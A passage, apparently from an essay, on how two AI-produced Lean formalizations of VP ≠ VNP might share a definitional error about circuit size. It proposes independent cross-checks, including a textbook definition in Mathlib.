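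The two developments could contain the same mistake for several reasons. Both models presumably learned complexity theory from much the same textbooks, papers and blog posts. OpenAI had written Lean definitions of arithmetic circuits by September, and Claude may have seen them. Some mistakes are also common, such as using tree size as circuit size. If both developments contained that mistake, both would still compile, every kernel would accept them, and the two companies would agree on a theorem about formulas rather than circuits.

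Someone could test part of this by machine, without reading either proof. They would copy the two definitions of a circuit into one Lean file and try to prove that each kind of circuit can be converted into the other with only a polynomial increase in size. They would not need to copy most of the 513,000 lines in the two repositories. If one company had counted tree size and the other had counted shared gates, no one could currently finish the proof, because nobody knows how to turn every small circuit into a polynomial-size tree.

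The attempt would succeed if both companies had made the same mistake. To catch a shared mistake, someone who worked on neither proof could write a third definition of VP and VNP, directly from a textbook, and try to derive VP ≠ VNP for it from Claude's theorem. The kernel would check the derivation. If Claude's circuits were too weak, the derivation would fail at the step that turns a small textbook circuit into a small circuit of Claude's kind. If the derivation succeeded, readers would only have to trust the third definition.

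Mathlib would be a good place for that definition. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers argued that Mathlib needs more of the definitions used to state open problems. He added that some of them first need enough basic lemmas to show that they are correct and usable. For circuits, one such lemma would be that the determinant is in VP.
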